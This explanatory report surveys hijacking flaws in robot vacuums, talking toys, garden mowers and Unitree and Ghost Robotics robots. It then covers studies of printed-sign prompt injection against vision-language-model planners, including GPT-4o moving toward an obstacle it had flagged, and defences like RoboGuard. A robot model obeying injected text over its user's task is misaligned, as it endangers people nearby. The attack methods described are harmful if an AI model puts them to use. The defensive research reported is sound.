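Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* raises the worry that AI coding tools will help people with less technical knowledge exploit such flaws. The Romo case is weak evidence for this because Azdoufal is a professional. It shows that a programmer with an AI assistant could get this far on a hobby project, but not whether a beginner could have too, or how much longer Azdoufal would have needed alone. To find out, researchers would have to give people of different skill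 levels the same robots, with and without an AI assistant, and compare the results.

Similar discoveries came well before such assistants. In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that DJI's developers had left access keys in public code, which exposed customers' flight logs and identity documents.

The security firm IOActive (2026) ran a broader test, using an AI system to examine a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot from three manufacturers. It found 38 flaws, 30 of them rated critical or high. This suggests that AI can find flaws in many kinds of robot. But IOActive's staff are specialists, so the result is better evidence of how much experts can examine with AI than of what a novice can do. Many of the flaws were also elementary. All three robots allowed access to important functions without credentials, and the exoskeleton accepted a Bluetooth connection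 from any device in range.

When flaws are this simple, AI may matter mainly by leading more people to look for them. Azdoufal presumably would not have examined DJI's servers if the controller program had seemed likely to take months to write. Manufacturers can use the same AI tools to check their products for flaws before selling them.

### Shark's vacuums

A much larger fleet had a similar flaw. In July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 reported that a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could give access to others. The exposed data included live video, maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who called it a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". According to CyberInsider, an attacker could gain deeper access than in the Romo case by running their own programs on the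 robots.

In 24 hours of observation, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region of the Amazon cloud service used by Shark's maker, SharkNinja. About 674,000 devices answered a test command. Neither figure counts robots taken over, but the smaller one is better evidence of exposure because a serial number shows only that a device exists, not that a command can reach it.

Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* reports that the researcher found it hard to estimate how many devices were affected, and harder still to identify which robots had certificates with excessive permissions that could be used against other robots. An attacker would first need one of these certificates.

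### Energize Lab's talking toys

Azdoufal was in the news again in October 2026 over Eiliko, a talking robot toy from Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes The Verge's investigation of the findings. Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The company's system had also compiled profiles of its users, including more than 31,000 children. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and distrustful of family members, information a swindler could use.

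To test the access, a reporter bought a toy and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes, then altered the toy's memory and the instructions to its language model. The toy began calling the reporter Martha, talked about a made-up car crash that had killed both parents, and maintained that the Earth is flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

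Some of the model's safeguards survived the changes. For example, the toy still advised against getting into a stranger's car when asked. But the model had no way to detect that an intruder had altered its memory and instructions, and its safeguards covered only some subjects. The toy can't drive into anyone, but it can still harm a child who believes what it says.

The altered speech was demonstrated on one toy. Azdoufal's claim that an attacker could change all 68,000 at once is an inference, though a reasonable one if the same access worked for every robot.

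### Yarbo's garden robots

Yarbo's garden robot, which sells for more than $7,000, can mow lawns, blow leaves or clear snow, depending on its attachment. In May 2026 the German researcher Andreas Makris showed that attackers could take over about 11,000 of these machines. As with the vacuums, access to one robot gave access to the rest because the messaging was poorly protected. The robots themselves also shared one administrator password, and Yarbo had built in a remote access channel that owners could not turn off. The channel survived a factory reset, according to a vulnerability record published by GCVE (2026).

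From Germany, Makris drove a 90-kilogram mower outside a family home in New York State, with The Verge's reporter present. Someone lay in the mower's path to show the danger. TechRadar says it was the reporter, but Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) says it was Makris. Both describe a staged demonstration, which involved far fewer machines than the 11,000 within reach.

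Most seriously, TechSpot reports that Makris could restart a robot after its owner had activated the emergency stop. An emergency stop protects people from a hijacker only if no remote command can cancel it. The mechanical brake on Serve Robotics' delivery robots is one example of a stop that does not depend on software. Makris also found Yarbo robots at businesses, university campuses and government buildings, and 12 within 3 kilometres of a large nuclear power plant, though their location does not give anyone access to the plant. Each robot revealed its owner's Wi-Fi password, which could help an intruder reach other devices on the same network.

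| Robots | Reachable | Controlled or tested | Functions exposed | Repair | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs X2, 2024 | Unknown | Several, by attackers | Steering, video, speaker | PIN fix disputed | Yes |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Nearly 7,000 | A test with a friend and a journalist's robot | Steering, video, microphone, floor plans | Main flaw closed by 11 February | DJI found no evidence |
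| Shark, 2026 | About 674,000 answered a test command | Number taken over unclear | Video, maps, Wi-Fi passwords, running programs | 20 July | None reported |
| Energize Lab, 2026 | About 68,000 | One reporter's toy | Conversations, profiles, memory, speech | Not confirmed | None reported |
| Yarbo, 2026 | About 11,000 | A staged demonstration | Steering, camera, location, Wi-Fi passwords | Promised in May | None reported |

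### How fast the makers closed the flaws

Like Kia and Subaru, DJI could repair its flaw without touching its customers' machines, and owners did not have to do anything. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the Romo problem itself in late January. It made changes on 8 and 10 February, and Galaxus, an online retailer with its own news pages, considers the gap closed since 11 February.

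DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the flaw, but shortly afterward Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting in. The first fix had not reached all of DJI's servers. Azdoufal had also found other flaws, and at least one was still open on 17 February. It was serious enough that The Verge agreed not to describe it. By 10 March DJI was saying that the issues were fully resolved.

SharkNinja acknowledged tokay0's report in March 2026 but didn't fix the flaw until a week after the researcher published it on 13 July. According to Tom's Hardware, the fix required only narrower permissions on the server and no new software for the robots, so the difficulty of updating hundreds of thousands of vacuums doesn't explain the delay. SharkNinja may have needed some time to check that stricter permissions wouldn't break owners' apps, but probably not four months. The company told Vacuum Wars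 that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

Yarbo's flaws are harder to fix because every robot stores the same password. New server permissions can stop customers from accessing one another's robots, but replacing the shared password takes new software on each machine. Yarbo's earlier updates restored that password even if an owner had changed it. The security firm ZeroPath has since described another Yarbo flaw, with its own CVE record, in addition to those published in May. Energize Lab would not answer questions about its toys, so their owners have no statement from the company on what it has repaired.

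Per-device permissions, under which each credential works for only one robot, would have contained the Romo and Shark flaws. They would not have protected the Ecovacs owners if the company is right that the intruders had the correct passwords, because a server treats anyone with the correct password as the owner. Stopping such an intruder requires a second check that the server itself enforces, as it should have done with the Ecovacs PIN.

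Many companies run disclosure programmes, which invite researchers to report flaws privately and often pay them. DJI told Azdoufal that it would pay $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ (2026). It had offered Finisterre the same sum in 2017, but with a contract that lawyers called unsignable, and then threatened him with legal action under an American anti-hacking law. DJI's response to Azdoufal was an improvement, but $30,000 is not a typical payment. DJI's *[DBBP25-01] January to March 2025 Bounties Announcement* (2025) lists eight reported flaws and total payments of just over $1,300, or about $160 each.

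In the best-known cases of 2026, private reports alone did not get the flaws fully fixed. Azdoufal took the Romo flaw to The Verge, which contacted DJI. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that Makris first wrote to Yarbo, which defended the remote access as deliberate and useful for solving customers' problems. Makris then also went to the press. These cases are not a fair sample, however, because flaws that companies fix promptly after a private report seldom make the news.

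Publishing a flaw before the maker has fixed it puts pressure on the company, but it also helps attackers find it. Shark's flaw was public for a week before it was fixed, apparently without harm to owners. The researchers who found the Ecovacs PIN flaw warned the company before presenting it in 2023, but X2 owners were still exposed when the hijackings began in May 2024.

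## Wireless takeover of four-legged and humanoid robots

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. Both researchers also exposed flaws in makers' servers. Finisterre had found DJI's exposed keys in 2017, and Makris later drove the Yarbo mower remotely from Germany.

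The flaw affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and the B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and the H1. They differ greatly in size and shape, but NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that they share firmware, the software built into each machine.

### The Bluetooth flaw of 2025

To connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, the owner uses a phone to send it the network's name and password over Bluetooth, as with many household devices. Unitree made two design errors in this step.

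The first was that the robots shared the same encryption keys, which were stored in their software. The robots accepted only encrypted set-up messages, but anyone who extracted the keys from one machine could use them on others. The robots also checked that the sender was an authorised user, but anyone who knew the keys could pass this check.

The second error was that the robot did not check the network name and password or treat them as plain text. An attacker could hide commands in them, and the robot would run those commands with unrestricted "root" privileges.

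Unitree's first error alone would have let a stranger change the robot's Wi-Fi settings but not run programs on it. The second error let an attacker run programs, but without the first, the attacker would have needed the owner's credentials.

The demonstration Makris and Finisterre published only restarted a robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also install a hidden program that copied the robot's data and stopped the owner from installing new firmware. An update that would protect an uncompromised robot might therefore never reach one that an attacker already controlled.

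Laboratories, universities and some police departments were using the robots, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. Makris was particularly concerned about Nottinghamshire Police in England, which had begun testing a Go2. The researchers tried to warn the force before publishing, but Makris said it ignored them. Nobody has reported an attack on the force's robot.

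### The dispute over disclosure

Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree in May 2025. By their account, the exchange made little progress and the company stopped answering in July. Makris posted the shared keys on social media that month, and the pair published full details of the flaw on 20 September, while the robots' firmware still contained it.

Unitree responded publicly on 29 September, writing that "some users" had found security problems, that it had begun work on them immediately, and that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. The researchers say they wrote to the company in May, which is hard to reconcile with "immediately". Unitree did not respond to IEEE Spectrum's questions, so the magazine had only the researchers' account of those months.

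Publishing the keys left owners exposed until they received an update, and most had no way of knowing they needed one. But private contact between May and July had achieved little, while the public statement came nine days after full disclosure. Makris also cited an earlier bad experience with Unitree over a hidden way into an older robot, the Go1.

The promised fixes did not end the problem. In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more flaws that let an attacker run programs on a Go2. In May, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covered an investigation by Benn Jordan, who ran commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password, the same kind of error as in 2025. That alone doesn't show that Unitree's repair failed, since the robot may never have received the update.

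A flaw published in October 2026 is stronger evidence of a recurring weakness. *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), an entry by the threat-tracking company OffSeq, describes another unchecked input in the Go2, in firmware versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. These are newer than version 1.1.8, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* lists among those with the 2025 flaw. Unitree may have corrected the original mistake and made a similar one elsewhere. OffSeq knew of no attacks using the new flaw. Its page recommends version 1.1.11.5, but that advice came from an AI system, and the page's field for a fixed version is empty.

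### The G1 flaws of 2026

On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, who had reported the February flaws, disclosed two more in the G1 EDU, the humanoid's research and teaching edition. Each gave an attacker control of the computer that runs the robot's movements. An attacker could exploit one after connecting to the robot's local network and the other over Bluetooth.

Unitree's design had improved in one respect since 2025. Each G1 now had its own key, which it gave out only in encrypted form and which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. A stranger standing next to the robot could obtain the encrypted key but couldn't read it.

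The servers, however, decrypted the key for anyone with a Unitree account. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the servers checked whether the account was valid but not whether the robot belonged to the account holder. DJI's server for the Romo vacuums had the same flaw. Once an attacker had the key, programming errors in the G1's Wi-Fi set-up allowed full control, much as in 2025.

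Unitree repaired the server first, adding the ownership check in July after Laflamme reported the problem in May, according to The Hacker News. This blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, and owners did not need to install anything. An attacker now needs either an account linked to that robot or a key obtained earlier. The remaining risk comes mainly from people who have had legitimate access to the robot and from anyone who collected keys before the repair. Replacing the keys would stop those who collected them earlier, but none of the published accounts mentions Unitree doing this.

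Fixing the errors in the robot itself took longer. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it is said to block the attack. Laflamme has not tested it, and there is no independent confirmation that it works.

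Relations between researcher and company had also improved, and Unitree was more responsive, at least in this case. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two flaws and that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The private report worked as intended, because Unitree closed the most dangerous gap before the public heard about it.

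Laflamme warned that an intruder could spy through the G1's cameras and microphones, walk the robot off its owner's premises or turn off its collision detection. The robot weighs about 40 kilograms, so it could injure a child if it walked into one. These are reasonable inferences from complete control of the movement computer, but the published accounts describe no test in which a hijacked G1 hit anything.

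### Spread from robot to robot

Makris, Finisterre and Laflamme called their attacks "wormable", meaning that they could spread from one robot to the next without anyone's help. A hijacked robot would search for other vulnerable robots within Bluetooth range and attack them, and each of those would do the same.

Whether a worm dies out or keeps growing depends on how many further robots each hijacked robot infects on average:

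R = k × p

Here k is the number of vulnerable robots that come within range of a hijacked one before somebody stops it, and p is the chance that the attack on each succeeds. If R is below 1, the spread dies out, and one hijacked robot leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) hijacked robots, including itself, or two when R is 0.5. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until the worm runs out of new robots to reach.

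Laflamme tested the spread of the 2026 attack only between two G1 robots in one room. One robot could infect the other, so p is greater than zero. The test couldn't measure k, which depends on where people keep their robots and how often they move them. IEEE Spectrum reports how the researchers said a worm would spread using the 2025 flaw, but doesn't report any test of it.

A robot alone in a house rarely comes near another, so a worm would probably stop there. In a laboratory with ten robots in one room, it could spread from the first to the other nine. It would be confined to the laboratory unless someone took an infected robot elsewhere, for instance to a trade fair or a competition. Such clusters may become more common, because the chipmaker Nvidia has chosen Unitree hardware for a standard research platform, as humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*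 notes.

Unitree could have stopped an outbreak more easily in the 2026 attack than in the 2025 one. A robot hijacked in 2025 already had the keys it needed to attack nearby robots, whereas in 2026 it needed a new key for each target, and Unitree's servers had to decrypt that key. The company could therefore have blocked the worm centrally, as Sprint had done for the Jeeps.

### Data sent to Unitree's servers

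Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, reported a separate problem with the G1 in September 2025. The robot was sending telemetry (data about its condition and surroundings) to servers in China without notifying its owner. It did so every five minutes, according to Ammon News. IEEE Spectrum reported that the data could include sound, images and maps of the robot's surroundings.

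In its statement of 29 September, Unitree acknowledged "network-related issues" along with the security flaws. The passage IEEE Spectrum quotes doesn't make clear whether Unitree meant the telemetry, so the statement is at most a partial reply.

Data collection is a different problem from takeover. A robot that reports to its manufacturer is working as designed, and nobody has gained control of it. The reporting may still breach the owner's privacy, or expose secrets if the robot works in a factory or police station. The remedies also differ. Unique keys would keep strangers from hijacking the robot, but it would still send data to its maker. An attacker with Bluetooth could still reach a robot whose internet connection had been cut to stop the telemetry.

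A manufacturer's connection can carry commands as well as data, as the home robots showed. There is evidence that the G1 sends telemetry, but it does not show that Unitree or anyone else has used the connection to steer one of the robots.

### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. In July 2026 Spain's INCIBE published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on three flaws that it rated as high severity. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found the flaws.

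The simplest flaw was the lack of a login on the Vision 60's control page, whereas Unitree's robots required a key, although a weak one. Anyone connected to the Vision 60's internal Wi-Fi could open the page, watch through the robot's cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. The Wi-Fi network's own protection may therefore be the only barrier.

The second flaw let a modified version of the control app join a live session without the real operator noticing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) describes the third, which may matter most to a soldier or a guard. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator, take over the robot and keep the operator from regaining control. The robot didn't check where its commands came from or whether someone had altered them on the way.

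All three flaws require the attacker to be on the robot's local network, so nobody could use them to take over Vision 60s from far away. But owners of robots that patrol fences or battlefields should expect hostile people nearby.

No fix appears to exist. INCIBE's advisory lists no solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found that this was still the case on 4 December, more than four months later. Ghost Robotics may have given military customers a fix without announcing it, and outsiders couldn't detect that, but the company's earlier record gives little reason to assume so. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41108* describes a critical flaw in the same robot from October 2025, also published through INCIBE. Ghost Robotics had released no patch for it at the time, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that had used it.

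### How typical these robots are

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November.

Of the 255 records that concern robots specifically, 167 (65%) involve flaws that attackers could exploit over a network without logging in or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own assessment, not a count of attacks.

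In the wider set of 1,134 records the group assessed, attackers could exploit 897 of the flaws over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. The Unitree and Ghost Robotics flaws fit this pattern.

The 65% is a share of published flaws, not of robots open to attack. A single record may cover four models, as the one for Unitree's 2025 flaw does, or one version of one app. The share also depends on which robots researchers choose to examine. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Suppose two manufacturers' robots have 20 flaws each, and researchers buy only the cheaper robot and find 15 of its flaws. The database would then show 15 flaws for one manufacturer and none for the other, even though both robots have 20.

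Researchers may also prefer to look for flaws that attackers can exploit remotely, because these are more serious and attract more attention. Network flaws would then make up a larger share of the database than of all existing flaws, including undiscovered ones.

The repair figure could be too low, because manufacturers may have quietly fixed some of the flaws that have no confirmed evidence of a fix. If the group's evidence is sound, manufacturers have repaired at least 50% of the flaws, and possibly considerably more. Even a confirmed fix protects only the robots whose owners install it, unless the manufacturer can make the repair on its servers.

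The group is also not independent of the security industry. According to its profile on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, the researchers behind LAB R7, part of the security firm VicOne, organise the group's "Robotic Hacking Village". VicOne also helped build the database, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* invites researchers to report robot flaws to the company. Because VicOne sells security, it benefits when robots look insecure. This doesn't make the counts wrong, since each record describes a publicly disclosed flaw that others can check, but it is a reason to be careful with judgments such as the classification of 81 flaws as safety-related.

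Older evidence also suggests that Unitree and Ghost Robotics are not unusual. In 2017 IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several manufacturers. Four of the six companies it contacted responded, two promised repairs but never made them, and one flaw took more than a year to fix. IOActive sees little change since then. Hypershell, whose exoskeleton was examined with AI in 2026, answered a message about the findings by saying that it was not accepting outside security research. Like VicOne, IOActive has a commercial interest in such findings, because it sells security testing.

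### Isolated networks and switched-off radios

Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree's robots to connect them only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to keep Bluetooth off until the robots were secure. An isolated network is one used only by the robot, with no route to the owner's other devices and preferably none to the internet. Isolation limits what an intruder can reach from the robot and can block telemetry.

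Network isolation does little against an attacker who enters over Bluetooth, since the attack doesn't pass through the owner's network. Paganini reports that the 2026 attack could also force a G1 to join a Wi-Fi network that the attacker controlled, which would undo the isolation. humanoid.guide concludes that isolation and limits on Bluetooth range reduce exposure but don't fix the robot's faulty authentication.

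Even experts can fail to isolate their robots from the internet. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) describes a search for robots that used the Robot Operating System, a widely used type of middleware, and were open to outsiders online. The researchers found two of their own, a drone and an industrial-style robot called Baxter, which they had exposed by accident and which could have hurt someone. They also took control of one of the exposed robots, with its owner's consent, to confirm that the danger was real.

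Turning off Bluetooth is more effective against the Unitree flaws, because it stops the robot from receiving an attacker's set-up messages. ZHAW, a Swiss university that owns a Unitree robot, considered itself unaffected by the 2025 flaw because it doesn't use Bluetooth. But a robot whose owner never used Bluetooth would still be vulnerable if its Bluetooth radio were on, because the flaw was that the robot accepted set-up messages from strangers.

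Owners may find it hard to turn the radio off. Mayoral-Vilches said that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". Manufacturers could make the robot easier to secure by having it accept set-up messages only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on its body. An attacker would then need physical access, and a hijacked robot could not infect its neighbours through set-up messages. The button would have to control the radio directly, or a software flaw might let an attacker bypass it.

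For the Vision 60, turning off the radio isn't practical, because the operator uses it to control the robot. The commands themselves need authentication.

### Signed updates and unique keys

Firmware updates need protection because they can overwrite every other safeguard. A manufacturer can digitally sign updates with a private key that never leaves its premises. The robot carries only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so someone who takes a robot apart finds nothing that would help forge an update.

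Unitree relied on encryption instead. *CVE-2026-1442*, a record in the Debian operating system's security tracker, reports that attackers could obtain the key material protecting the company's firmware and then alter an update that the robot would still accept as genuine. The problem appeared to affect every Unitree product on sale in late February 2026. There was no publicly documented way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge, so an attacker would still have had to trick the owner or find another way to install it.

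The best evidence for checking updates comes from the Jeep attack. Miller doubted that it would have reached the car's controls if one chip had verified its new software. Signed updates would not have stopped the Unitree Bluetooth attacks, which ran commands without installing an update. They might have made it harder for an intruder to leave a lasting change, but only if the robot also checked its software at every startup, using hardware that an intruder with root privileges couldn't alter.

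There is better evidence for unique keys, because Unitree used shared keys in one case and separate keys in the other. In 2025, the key from one robot worked on others, and the problem could be fully fixed only by installing new software on every robot. In 2026, separate keys did not stop Laflamme from taking over a G1, but they meant the attack had to go through Unitree's servers, where the company could block it for all owners at once. Other parts of the software had also changed, so the keys may not account for all of the difference.

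Separate keys also have to cover everything worth protecting. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that the G1 encrypted its configuration files in two layers. The design was inventive but relied on fixed keys, so an attacker who had them could work on the files without being near the robot.

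## Printed signs that redirect robots guided by language models

The attacks on Unitree's robots needed a radio and a flaw in the robots' software. When a robot plans its actions with a vision-language model, an attacker may be able to redirect it with a printed sign, without connecting to the robot or tampering with its model during training. The main tests of such signs were laboratory experiments with simulators, photographs and small research robots.

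### Why a model may treat a sign as an order

A vision-language model converts the camera image and its written instructions into the same internal form before it decides anything. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe this as

y = F(V(I), T(p))

Here I is the image and p is the written prompt, which contains the user's request. V and T turn them into numbers of the same kind, and the language model F combines these to produce the output y, such as a command to brake. F therefore receives words on a sign and words from the user as parts of the same input. Following a sign is also often sensible, because most real signs are true and the model has learned from many of them.

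Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) contrasts it with direct injection, in which the attacker alters the task before it reaches the robot, for example by breaking into the system that assigns tasks. An attacker using a sign doesn't need the computer access that direct injection requires, and only has to put the sign where the robot will see it.

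A printed order can redirect a robot when the language model wrongly treats its words as instructions to follow. Unlike a spoofed lidar or an altered stop sign, the order causes no sensing error, so comparing the camera with lidar or radar doesn't help.

In one of the Santa Cruz tests, OpenAI's model GPT-4o detected an obstacle in front of a small robot car and wrote that the car might collide with something if it moved forward. It still gave the command to move forward because a sign suggested that this was safe.

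The researchers also tried a computed pattern without words on a different model. In a drone-landing task, a pattern covering 5.5% of the image raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to only 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to only 40%.

### The Santa Cruz trials

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the study with two collaborators at Johns Hopkins University. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, without training either one further for the tasks.

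In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the sign was on the crowded one. In the driving task, a research system called DriveLM chose an action based on photographs of real streets. The researchers added the signs to the photographs digitally. In the search task, a drone looked for a police car, and the attacker labelled an ordinary car to attract the drone.

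For the physical test, the researchers placed a second vehicle in front of a small robot car, so the right command was to stop. They put a printed sign on or beside the obstacle and photographed the scene with the robot's camera in different positions and lighting.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

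| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The paper's headline figure for driving, 81.8%, is GPT-4o's result on the images used to design the signs. The rate on new images was almost identical, so the signs did not depend on one view. But both rates come from tests in which the model chose an action for a still photograph, without moving a car.

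The results for InternVL are harder to interpret because it made many mistakes even when no sign was present. In the driving task, its rate of wrong answers rose from 33% to 51% with the sign, but the error ranges overlap. GPT-4o's rate rose from 2% to 82%, almost certainly because of the sign.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone acted on the model's choice between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. The drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but on the debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. This is better evidence than the photographs that a bad decision leads to a bad outcome. However, the drone repeated the same flight towards the same two roofs, so the 92% may not apply elsewhere.

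UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes the robot car driving itself through the corridors of an engineering building and reports that the printed signs overrode its navigation. The percentages for the car are based on commands given in response to camera images, not on collisions. An independent brake like the one on Serve Robotics' delivery robots might have prevented a collision after a wrong command, but it would not have stopped a drone from choosing the wrong roof.

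The conditions favoured the attacker in some respects, because the researchers could query the same model that the robot used and knew the robot's task and standing instructions. GPT-4o still chose to stop for pedestrians when shown two of the simpler signs. An earlier method of designing misleading text succeeded in only 6% of GPT-4o's landing decisions, compared with 73% for the new method on the same images. A hastily written sign would probably succeed much less often than the table suggests.

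The prepared signs, however, also worked in images with simulated rain. Some worked in Chinese and Spanish, and a filter that looked only for English commands would miss those. In one example, a prepared sign overrode a real stop sign in the same scene.

### How often a model obeys a note

A second study used notes that the researchers had not tuned to any model. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, and asked three models what a robot arm should pick up and where it should put it. They tried 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting across 5,670 trials.

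The attacker's chosen outcome occurred in 27.0% of attacks on GPT-4o, 29.4% of those on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% of those on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. It never occurred with the greeting, so writing alone did not cause the errors. As in most of the Santa Cruz tests, the researchers scored the models' plans, not the robot's movements.

The models also wrote short explanations of their plans, which allowed Samarakoon and colleagues to divide the success rate into two parts:

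P(success) ≈ P(mention) × P(obey | mention)

The first term is how often the model's explanation mentions the note, and the second is how often the model follows the note when its explanation mentions it.

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys if it mentions it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5% |

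Attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini succeeded at similar rates, but for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the notes more often, while GPT-4o was more likely to follow the ones it mentioned. The model's explanation referred to the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, which suggests that the models recognized the note and deferred to it. Models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached their answers, but such consistent references would be surprising if the note had played no part.

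Notes worked best when they were written as if they came from an operator or a safety system. These succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user worded the task, but in at most 13% on Qwen. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. More detailed instructions from the user sometimes made the robot easier to redirect. When the user spelled out the sorting rule, notes that replaced the rule succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini, but such notes always failed with the two shorter commands.

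All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025. A newer model might read small or distant writing better, which would raise the first term of the formula, but be less likely to follow instructions in it, which would lower the second. We therefore can't tell from the older figures whether current models are safer. UC Santa Cruz presents its work as preparation for future attacks and describes no malicious use of a sign.

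### Ignoring or covering the text

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences. One told the model to ignore writing in the scene, which reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Another asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan matched the user's command, which reduced the rate to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. On Qwen, the rate was zero with either defence.

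The third defence used text-recognition software to find writing in the image and cover it before the model saw it. No attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. But a robot that can't read can't tell two medicine bottles apart by their labels or find a numbered shelf in a warehouse. The test didn't reveal this drawback because it measured only fruit sorting, which requires no reading.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

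Another approach is to check the plan before the robot moves, without restricting what the planner reads. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got three robot systems run by language models to accept harmful requests. The researchers then developed a safeguard called RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025).

RoboGuard starts with general safety rules written by people. It also has a map of the places and objects around the robot. A separate, trusted language model uses the map to turn the rules into specific ones for the current scene. This model doesn't receive the user's request, so a user can't persuade it to relax the rules.

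The trusted model writes the specific rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, never or eventually. Ordinary software can then check each step of the plan against these rules.

Suppose a robot works in an office, and one general rule forbids it to block an emergency exit. The map shows a storeroom, a reception desk and a north door, which it marks as an emergency exit. The trusted model might write

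G ¬b

where b means "the robot leaves an object at the north door", ¬ means "not" and G means "at every step". The rule therefore forbids the robot from ever leaving anything there.

A user asks the robot to take a box out of the storeroom, and the planner could respond with either of two plans:

- **Plan A:** go to the storeroom, pick up the box, go to reception, put the box down.
- **Plan B:** go to the storeroom, pick up the box, go to the north door, put the box down.

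Plan A passes because b is false at all four steps, but plan B fails because b becomes true at the fourth. RoboGuard then looks for an alternative to plan B that obeys the rules and does as much as possible of what the user wanted.

The final check doesn't depend on how anyone worded the request. Plan B fails the check whether it came from a sign, a mistake by the planner or a user who gave a reassuring reason for it. Earlier steps still depend on the judgment of language models, because one model writes the plan and another translates the rules.

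### How well RoboGuard works

In its developers' tests, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that got through from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings, 5.2% got through. The robot still completed all of its safe tasks. The check took one call to a language model and used about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words.

These tests used harmful requests from users, not signs. RoboGuard should also be able to catch a dangerous plan that came from a sign, because it examines the plan and not what caused it, but this is an inference.

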